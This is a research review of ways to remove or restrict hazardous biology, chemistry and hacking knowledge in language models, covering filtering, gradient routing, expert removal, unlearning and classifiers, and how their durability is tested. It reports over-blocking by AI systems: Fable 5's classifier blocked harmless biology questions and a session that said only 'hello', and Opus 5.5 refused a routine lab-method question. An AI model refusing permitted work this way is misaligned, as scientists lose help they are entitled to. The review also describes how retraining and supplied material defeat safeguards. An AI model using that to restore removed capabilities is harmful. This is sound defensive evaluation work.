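The two studies disagree about how model size affects retraining. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recovered with a smaller share of their pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. They had expected the opposite, because larger models usually learn faster from each example. The larger models did learn faster, but they had so much more to regain that they still needed a larger share.

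The results disagree partly because the experiments gave models different amounts of pretraining data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, as developers normally do, so the pretraining total against which they measured recovery grew very quickly. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If larger models need more training to recover a capability, that training can therefore be a falling share of pretraining in the first design and a rising share in the second.

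The results also differ on whether larger models need more tokens to recover. In the medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, models trained on filtered documents needed 0.13 million tokens at the smallest size and 0.10 million at the largest, so greater size added no protection in terms of data. The protein models needed clearly more tokens as they grew from 150 million to 650 million parameters. It is unclear whether the 3-billion-parameter model needed more tokens than the 650-million one, fewer or about the same, because it uses 4.1 times as much computing per token and its recovery took between three and six times as much computing in total.

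For an attacker, the total compute required matters more than the share, and that total rose with model size in the protein study. How steeply it would rise in models hundreds or thousands of times larger is unknown. It would grow in proportion to model size if the number of tokens needed stayed the same, and faster if that number also grew. In the second case, filtering could become a serious obstacle for frontier models, as Maiwald and colleagues think possible.

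### Material supplied in the prompt

A user may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining a filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, written for the study from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract at hand. The models did well when the prompt included the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

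Circuit breaking worked better in this test. Models with that safeguard answered poorly even when given the passage, and combining it with filtering also made the models more resistant to several other attacks. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied material.

The team points out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it without the model's help, which limits the danger the model adds. This is true of a single fact in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring when a model can search many papers, compare them and apply them to a user's particular problem, which is much of what an expert adviser does. A general model learns those skills from harmless material, so filtering out hazardous biology would not remove them.

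A company that hosts its own model could use the same property by training one filtered model for everybody and letting verified scientists connect it to a restricted library of the missing material. The company would not have to maintain a second model for them, and could withdraw access to the library at any time.

### Filtering in a public frontier model

Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. For biology and chemistry, no developer of a large general model appears to have published scores for versions trained with and without the hazardous material.

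The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published such a comparison for hacking. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments it used in training, and tried to keep general programming skill. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

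In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without removing the cyber material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The new training would thus have added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the cyber material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

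The release met Moonshot's own standard. The company scored a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7% on the same test, and considers K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models. But staying just below the frontier is a much weaker goal than removing a capability. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 were about equally good at attacking three simulated computer networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level of capability, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners in June.

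The small effect of the cuts may be related to how Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. If Moonshot did not filter K3's training data, K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and leaving the subject out of later training would not have erased it.

The subject itself is probably a bigger reason. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. Much of hacking consists of reading code, finding mistakes in it and writing more code, which are the skills Moonshot wanted to keep. Hazardous biology depends more on specialized facts, so a filter may remove more of it. But planning an experiment or working out why one failed also takes general scientific skill that a developer would want to keep.

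## Experiments that confine knowledge to removable parts of a model

Filtering withholds hazardous material from every user, whereas knowledge localization is meant to let one training run serve both the public and verified researchers. Whether it can depends on how well training confines the hazardous knowledge to the removable part of the model.

### Choosing which weights learn

For each training example, the algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to reduce the error. Normally all the weights then change slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that lets the developer decide which weights learn from which text. In its simplest form, the developer multiplies the gradient by a mask:

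gradient used = calculated gradient × mask

A weight learns from a training example if its mask is 1 and stays unchanged if its mask is 0. For text labeled as virology, the developer can set the mask to 1 in a small reserved part of the network and to 0 everywhere else. The whole network still helps predict the text, so the reserved part can rely on the rest for grammar and general knowledge. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes anything that only those weights had learned.

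Cloud and colleagues tried confining virology knowledge to a removable part of a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of the network. Switching off that part badly damaged the model's performance on all kinds of text, so they repaired it with 32 training steps on ordinary text. They then tested the removal with a very weak attack, retraining the model on only two virology documents. Its loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than before the removal, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The virology increase was almost the same, 0.171, when they left the 20 words out of the score, so the removal had affected more than those words.

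### Taking biology out of a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word separately. They then treated three groups of text differently.

| Text | Parts that help to predict it | Parts that learn from it |
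|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Only the reserved part |
| A sample labeled as other subjects | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Everything else | All | All |

Training on the sample of other subjects teaches the model to work without the reserved part, so switching it off later does less damage.

The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, it trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, it worked out how much training an ordinary model would need to reach the same losses.

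SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter but also weakened the model's other knowledge. On biology, the SGTM model did only as well as an ordinary model with 99% less training, compared with 95–96% less for the filtered models. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent reduction in training was 38% for SGTM, 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the wide one. On general knowledge, the SGTM model did as well as an ordinary model with 5–6% less training, while the filtered models matched one with 10–15% more because they had spent more of their training on other articles.

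The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model on biology. This took 92 million tokens of biology for SGTM and the wide filter, 85 million for the narrow filter, and only 13 million for a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. Undoing SGTM therefore took about seven times as much biology text as undoing RMU, but little or no more than undoing filtering. The Wikipedia collection contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject after SGTM or filtering took about two-thirds of that amount.

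The version for trusted users, with the reserved part switched on, did only as well on biology as an ordinary model with 85% less training, so a biologist would have gained little from access to it. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30%, but they also left more biology in the public version, whose penalty fell from 99% to 88%. A developer who wants one model to serve both groups would have to balance performance for trusted users against removal from the public version.

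### Separate modules for four subjects

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method designed with several user groups in mind. In their main experiment, a core learned from web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and separate modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. The model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each special subject.

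They measured success with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size that trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ its full training

If the restricted model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps, the compute ratio is 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6. A good method gives a ratio near 1 for subjects the model should keep and a low ratio for those it should lose.

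A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its knowledge of virology. Predicting a virology paper depends partly on ordinary English, which the restricted model has learned anyway. Loss also falls slowly late in training, so a model with a ratio of 0.6 may predict the text only slightly worse than the ordinary model.

The team's smaller experiment on children's stories shows how the methods compare. The "subjects" were four story topics, including alien encounters. The last column gives the ratio after brief retraining on the removed topics.

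| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add-on modules trained afterwards | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering gave nearly identical results, while retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning. The pattern was similar with the four technical subjects. Producing five versions of the model took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. GRAM's modules can be turned on in any combination, so four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 versions. Virology performance stayed about the same when the other three modules were also on.

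The add-on modules in the table are a simpler alternative. The developer trains the core without the special subjects, freezes it, and trains a small add-on for each subject. In the technical experiment this worked about as well as GRAM, although performance generally dropped when several add-ons were active at once. A developer with well-labeled data and only one or two restricted subjects might therefore not need gradient routing.

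### Why missing labels do less harm

Gradient routing has the clearest advantage when labels are incomplete, as they would be in real pretraining data. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the add-on method had to treat the unlabeled half as general text, so the core learned whatever virology or cybersecurity it contained. GRAM let every part of the network learn from the unlabeled text. With all the modules switched off, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other methods. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

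The likely reason is absorption, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. The reserved part first learns to recognize and predict virology from the labeled texts. When the model later trains on an unlabeled virology text, the reserved part already predicts much of it correctly, so little error remains to change the other weights. The knowledge then keeps accumulating where the developer can remove it. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal signals. After training, that position was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

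Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to remove the Spanish, and left 20% of it unlabeled. The model saw 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After the removal, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

By the same measure, a filter lets through 100% of what it misses. The share that escaped fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The weights that the unlabeled Spanish texts would change most were mainly in the reserved part, as absorption predicts.

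This is good evidence that absorption occurs, but Spanish and English are unusually easy to tell apart. Hazardous virology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary medicine, so the reserved part might absorb less of the virology or too much of the medicine. Roland and colleagues did not directly test whether absorption explains their result. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results with half the labels missing, so developers might have to adjust the design to suit the quality of their labels.

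### Larger models and a fixed recovery test

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the only special subject the model kept. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, both methods removed more of the unwanted subjects, while performance on general text barely changed. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language from any text, whereas larger ones also learn the details of a subject, which a restricted model can't learn from other text. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes and changed the training procedure at 5 billion parameters, which made the virology result there unusually high.

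The removed subjects also seemed harder to restore in larger models, but the test became relatively weaker as the models grew, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. It always used about half a million tokens from each removed subject. That was more than a fifth of the subject's tokens in the smallest ordinary model's training data, but about 1.3% at 800 million parameters and only about 0.2% at 5 billion. Shilov and colleagues used up to 92 million tokens on a much smaller model, so GRAM has not yet been tested against a comparable attack.

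### How much the parts should share

Learning about a restricted subject and learning general knowledge can improve each other, so separating them completely can make a model perform worse. Roland and colleagues varied how often texts on the special story topics could change the core. When these texts could never change it, the compute ratio was 0.88 for topics the model should keep and 0.69 for those it should lose. Letting them always change it raised the ratios to 1.04 and 0.89. More sharing therefore improved the trusted version but made the public version less restricted.

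Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan argue in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) that earlier gradient routing isolates subjects too strictly and becomes impractical with many subjects, because each needs its own part of the network. In their design, every text can change a shared core, and each source also has its own combination of units from a common pool. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and could switch off the units for any one article. The model then mostly lost facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles repeated.

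This is useful for removing a copyrighted or private document but less useful for removing a hazardous subject, because knowledge repeated in many sources stays in the core. A developer would have to treat the whole subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. That removal withstood retraining that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. *Pristine Models* (2026), which trains a detachable branch for unsafe concepts, reports that unsafe knowledge separates poorly unless the developer explicitly controls the separation.

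### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place before pretraining, so they can't be applied to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presented REX, a method for moving hazardous knowledge within a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each piece of text to only a few of them, typically eight out of 128 or 256 in the models tested.

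REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text activates much more often than ordinary text does, and then weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones, while the router learns to separate the two kinds of text. The developer then removes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

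Jin and colleagues tested three open-weight models on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. They also trained the models further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers with the life-science material removed.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts cut out | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
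| Experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Further training with the experts in place, then cut out | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU without REX, after further training | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

In the paper's main result for Qwen3.5, further training raised the score only from 32.4% to 42.8%. For that test, the researchers put the new experts back after the RMU step, trained the complete model and then removed the experts again. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version can't because it lacks the experts. The researchers also trained the model without the experts, which is the closest test of what a downloader could do, and the score rose to 63.0%.

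The training material contained no life science, so much of the knowledge must have survived both the removal of experts and RMU. Further training returned the scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their levels before RMU. This suggests that removing the experts durably lowered the scores by about 20 percentage points and that RMU only hid the remaining knowledge. The result is still much better than with RMU alone, but less durable than filtering, which fine-tuning on ordinary text did not weaken in *Deep Ignorance*.

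REX was more durable in cybersecurity. The original models scored 51–59% on cybersecurity questions, and the cleaned models scored 26–29%. Further training without the new experts raised all three cleaned models to about 36%.

REX's trusted version also performed better than SGTM's did in its main experiment. With the new experts in place, the further-trained models scored 2.3 to 5.9 points lower on biology than the original models did after the same training. Before further training, the public versions lost 4.0 to 5.6 points on MMLU, the general exam. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of that exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, so a nurse or medical student would notice the removal more than most other users.

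### What separates these methods from a public product

SGTM and GRAM have only been used to train models that are small by current standards. Their main results measure how well a model predicts text, which is related to its usefulness but doesn't show whether it could help someone plan an experiment. Shilov and colleagues did not use WMDP because their models were too small to give meaningful results on it. REX has been tested on larger models and with a knowledge test, but not on long practical tasks. None of these experiments removed chemistry as a separate subject.

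Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the training that commercial models receive after pretraining would strengthen or weaken the separation in GRAM. In the REX results, the public models kept less hazardous knowledge when the removable experts were present during the later training. A company using GRAM might also need to keep its modules attached until the last stage of training, and then test each version it planned to offer.

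Separating knowledge within a model can't resolve every case of dual use. Where harmless and dangerous knowledge overlap, Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing might allow a better compromise than filtering. Routing, like filtering, would leave general scientific reasoning in the model.

The published GRAM experiments did not include a production system. Roland and colleagues expect that building one would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic employs some of the people behind SGTM and GRAM, and it supplied computing for GRAM's larger experiments. But it attributes the difference between its public Fable models and its restricted Mythos models to safeguards, and does not mention removable modules.

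## How coverage is tested across domains

Blocking, unlearning, filtering and localization all depend on separating the material a developer wants to restrict from everything else. Coverage is the share of the restricted material that a measure reaches. To test coverage, researchers need examples already known to be hazardous or harmless. Public collections contain more than a thousand test questions for biology and a few hundred for chemistry, but questions are of little use for testing defenses against model extraction.

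### Drawing the boundary and counting mistakes

For a deployed model, the boundary between allowed and blocked content can start as written rules. Anthropic uses its biology "constitution" to produce training examples for the classifier, so any vagueness in the rules carries over into what the classifier blocks.

For pretraining data, labeled documents usually set the initial boundary. *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 papers on topics close to hazardous biology and 66,360 on general biology, both collected for the WMDP test. The same facts could appear in a lecture or a news story, so the team had a language model rewrite some of the papers in other forms. A larger model produced the word list for the first stage of filtering. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology, but the remaining 6,178 included ordinary laboratory terms such as "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that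 makes cells glow.

A filter or classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a false negative is a hazardous item that it misses. Two measures summarize how often this happens:

precision = hazardous items flagged ÷ all items flagged

recall = hazardous items flagged ÷ all hazardous items

On the larger of two test sets, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. For every 1,000 hazardous documents, this means:

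hazardous documents caught = 1,000 × 0.98 = 980, with 20 missed

all documents flagged = 980 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 2,230

harmless documents dropped = 2,230 − 980 = 1,250

More than half of what the word list removed in this test was therefore harmless. Losing it did little damage to the model's general performance, because the list flagged only about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter lowered the average score on general tests by about half a percentage point. When the team had the second-stage classifier review every flagged document, the general average was nearly two points higher than with the strictest filter, and the average score on hazardous biology rose only from 29.9% to 30.5%.

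Both percentages depend on the test documents. The word list had already flagged every web page in the test, so the test could not reveal any hazardous pages that the list had missed. The measured precision is also higher than it would be on ordinary web text, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous. When a language model checked about 75,000 flagged web pages, it classified only about 11% of them as hazardous.

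Developers can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, rejected any document with a passage that its second-stage classifier rated more than about 1% likely to be hazardous.

### Why a few misses may matter more in larger models

Missing 20 of every 1,000 hazardous documents can leave many in a pretraining collection because these collections are so large. The one in *Deep Ignorance* had about 410 million documents, and the word list flagged about 35 million of them. If 11% of the flagged documents were hazardous and the list caught 98% of all hazardous documents, it missed about 80,000. This is a rough estimate, and many of the missed documents may contain little of use.

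Rathi and Radford tested how much such mistakes matter by randomly reversing some labels in their medical filter. When the filter was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. A less accurate filter could still work well if they set it to remove far more text, because larger models could learn other subjects from what remained. But the strictest settings also made the models worse at those subjects.

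Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they could learn more from the same few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective as models grow, up to a point, and then less effective. They did not see this decline, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion.

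Labeling may also become harder. In the experiments, the models that labeled the text were far more capable than the models trained on it, but a company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labeling. Labels also identify text about a subject, which may not be the same as the text that teaches a dangerous skill.

### Fable 5's biology boundary

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests. It divides these requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless (the "safety margin"), and clearly harmless. The launch classifier blocked the first two groups and much of the rest.

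*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published online in June, shows how far the block extended. It used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
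| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The sample is small and covers the classifier at only one point in time, but it suggests that the classifier was reacting more to biology in general than to danger. The test contained no hazardous questions, so it could measure false positives but not false negatives.

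According to Silicon Canals, reporters found that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 when asked what mitochondria are, and when asked about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reported a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which the only input was "hello!".

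Something other than the user's message can trigger a block like that. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. It is unclear whether this explains Famulare's case, since Famulare reported that no files or tool results were present.

Anthropic accepted such false positives because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, while a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. The company also argued that good and bad uses often involve the same subject matter. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Sophisticated groups can exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

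Anthropic announced a narrower classifier on August 7, 2026. To build it, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company kept a safety margin.

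The 85% reduction does not measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. A classifier that ignored a random 85% of the requests it used to flag would produce the same reduction while letting most harmful requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement does not include the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change. Publishing the test questions could help attackers, but publishing only an overall rate on a private test set would reveal little to them.

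Anthropic's help page now lists drug design among the blocked subjects. It also states that, as of September 2026, the biology, distillation and frontier AI development classifiers had the lowest false positive rates of all its categories, but again gives no figures. The company is confident enough to charge developers for requests that these classifiers block before the model answers, partly to discourage coordinated attacks. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories.

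Some of the fallback models also have stricter limits than before. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could also be used to make weapons. Later that month, Constantinides and Quick (2026) reported in *Asking open models about molecular biology* that they had asked several models about a method of preparing patient samples for DNA sequencing. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best answers from two of the open-weight models at 85% and the answer from Opus 5 at 75%.

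This was one question with one judge, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses such work. But it shows that false positives can reduce safety as well as convenience, because if scientists move to open-weight models that they run themselves, no company can watch for misuse.

### What the biology questions measure

Most removal studies test biology with WMDP. Researchers now commonly use a smaller version than the original. *ICCU* (2026) reports that it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

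The biology questions cover six areas, including dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons and the viruses that scientists use to deliver genes into cells. Li and colleagues checked whether these safer questions can stand in for dangerous ones by using 122 questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

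That is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive facts, but it doesn't show that they can stand in for practical skill. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. The questions also don't test whether a model can interpret a photograph of an experiment or use software tools.

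*Deep Ignorance* dropped questions that were easy to guess and had made filtering look more effective than it was. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored 50–55%, and all three were right on the same 405 biology questions, nearly a third of the set. On the full set, the strictest filter lowered the score by 12.9 points, from 52.8% to 39.9%. Without the 405 questions, it lowered the score by 8.5 points, from 43.2% to 34.7%.

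The form of the question also matters. The same filtered model scored only 24.4% on the harder version of the test, which suggests that almost no knowledge remained. Its multiple-choice result suggests that some did, but the model may have been using general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

Today's stronger models are approaching the test's upper limit. In the REX experiments, two open-weight models scored above 83% before any removal, which leaves little room to distinguish them from more capable ones. Experts have written harder questions, such as the virology questions with images that Anthropic uses. Models have more room to improve on these, but even Opus 4.8 beats the human experts, so beating experts no longer distinguishes the most capable models.

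Scores on question sets are also hard to interpret when a product has a classifier, because refusals can lower them and fallback answers come from another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had answered. Testers therefore need access to the model without its classifiers to check whether a capability has been removed, and access to the complete product to check whether it is blocked.

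### The gap in chemistry

Chemistry has far fewer public questions than biology and fewer removal experiments. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions cover the stages of a chemical attack, from obtaining materials to using the weapon. Facts within these topics vary widely in danger, so the question writers chose facts near the limit of what they considered safe to publish. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only to measure hazards, not to test unlearning, and their check with unpublished questions covered only biology.

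Many later studies also leave out chemistry. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lists chemistry as one of WMDP's three subjects but reports results only for biology and cybersecurity. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the scores for the same two subjects into a single measure of forgetting. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), which tests whether unlearning lasts through a conversation, also covers only those two subjects.

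*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026) is an exception because it treats chemistry as a separate target for unlearning. Its method, LOCUS, starts with pairs of similar prompts, one hazardous and one harmless. It swaps the model's internal signals between the two to find which parts of the network matter most for the hazardous answer. It then changes only a small share of the weights in those parts, in directions that should have little effect on other abilities. The table gives scores before and after unlearning.

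| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 37.8% | 61.7% → 39.9% | 59.9% → 38.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 60.9% → 39.0% | 58.1% → 40.6% | 57.2% → 40.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 58.6% → 39.8% | 56.3% → 41.4% | 55.1% → 40.8% |

The models kept about 95% of their performance on general tests. Unlearning worked almost as well for chemistry as for biology, but it was far from complete. Guessing scores 25%, so the Qwen model lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing in chemistry:

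(59.9 − 38.9) ÷ (59.9 − 25) = 21.0 ÷ 34.9 ≈ 60%

The other two models lost about half of theirs. Further training on the target subject also restored much of the lost performance, although more slowly than with the comparison methods. The main recovery results give one WMDP score, so they don't show whether chemistry returns faster or slower than the other subjects. Because LOCUS uses WMDP-style questions both to find the knowledge and to test its removal, the results may not carry over to open-ended requests.

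Apart from that study, the evidence is indirect. It includes Anthropic's combined filtering score for all weapons subjects and the chemistry scores that Łucki and colleagues recorded after unlearning other subjects. No published study appears to have filtered out hazardous chemistry alone and then measured how much training restores that knowledge. Chemistry-specific results are also missing for blocking. Fable 5's classifiers cover chemistry, but the 85% figure for the August update is for biology, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for chemistry.

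Results from biology can't show how well capability removal works in chemistry. A filter can remove rare facts about particular viruses and leave most biology intact. Much of hazardous chemistry may depend more on general knowledge of reactions, purification and laboratory work, which industry and teaching also need. If so, removing it would either damage more useful knowledge or leave more of the hazardous capability in place, but nobody has measured this well enough to know.

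### Testing extraction on traffic

No list of questions can measure how much model extraction a safeguard catches, because people copying a model mostly ask it ordinary questions. The exception is prompts that try to expose the model's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's help page, Fable models block these prompts without falling back to another model. Testers could write a few hundred of them, add harmless questions about reasoning, and calculate the safeguard's precision and recall.

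For everything else, testing has to follow an account or a group of accounts over time. A realistic test would insert known copying into real customer traffic and vary how many accounts the copiers use and how much ordinary activity they mix in. The harmless traffic should include honest customers who also send thousands of similar requests, such as a company that summarizes legal documents. The test would mainly measure how much useful data a copier had collected before the provider noticed.

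Precision is a particular problem because copying is probably rare. The detector that Liu and colleagues presented in June caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries were copying and gave false alarms on 0.3% of normal ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 batches contain copying at that level. The detector would find about 94 of them and raise about 300 false alarms:

precision = 94 ÷ (94 + 300) ≈ 24%

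About three-quarters of the alarms would involve innocent customers, even though the detector rarely misjudges any one batch. A provider could use such an alarm to start an investigation but not to close an account. Only providers have the traffic needed for a realistic test.

### Why one good result does not carry over

Developers define each domain separately, so a safeguard designed for one can leave another completely uncovered. *Deep Ignorance* trained its biology classifier with documents on chemistry, physics and cybersecurity as examples of harmless text. This made the classifier more specific to biology, but it also made it let text on those other subjects through. A perfect score on hazardous biology would therefore not show whether hazardous chemistry is covered.

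Unlearning has the same limitation. Das and Roy found that removing one hazardous subject had little effect on the other two. They consider this a strength because it shows the method is precise, but it also means developers have to remove each subject separately and test each removal.

Within one domain, a good average can hide a serious gap. Suppose that a biology test has six topics of equal size. A model that guesses on five of them and scores 85% on the sixth has an average of 35%:

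(5 × 25 + 85) ÷ 6 = 35

A model that knew one topic well and guessed on the rest could get almost exactly the same average score as the strictly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* did after the team removed the easily guessed questions. Nothing suggests that the filtered model knew one topic so well, but the average alone can't rule it out. The protein models trained without some groups of viruses were worse mainly at those groups, so uneven coverage is a real possibility, and one remaining topic may be enough for an attacker.

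Coverage can also differ between languages. *Deep Ignorance* filtered an English-language web collection with English terms, so its recall figure doesn't apply to Chinese or Russian text. A developer that trains on many languages would need labeled documents and a separate recall figure for each one.

Finer boundaries are also harder to enforce after filtering. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could still recognize whether a passage was medical but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse medical questions as a group, but it would be much less reliable at refusing questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another.

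## What evaluations would show that a removed capability stays removed

Coverage tests measure how much of a restricted subject a safeguard covers when the test is run. A removed capability can return later if a user rewords a question, retrains the model or supplies the missing material, or if the developer updates the model for unrelated reasons. Evaluations range from exam questions to trials with human participants, and a model may pass the easier ones but fail the harder ones.

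### Two models to compare with

The treated model's own score is hard to interpret without two others. One comes from a model trained in the same way on all the data, which has the full capability. The other comes from a model that never saw the restricted material, which sets the standard for complete removal. Both need the same retraining as the treated model, because any model can learn something from the retraining material. Suppose that afterwards the treated model scores 60%, the never-taught model 45% and the full model 70%:

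share of the full model's advantage regained = (60 − 45) ÷ (70 − 45) = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

If the treated model started at 26%, a tester without the other two models would see its score rise 34 points but couldn't tell whether the rise came from surviving knowledge, new learning or both. A treated model that reached only 45% would have performed like one that had never learned the subject.

With data filtering, the treated model is already close to the never-taught one, so comparing it with the full model is more important. Maiwald and colleagues counted a protein model as recovered only when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Training extra versions of a frontier model would be very expensive, but a developer could train small versions of all three models and check whether the differences between them grow or shrink with size.

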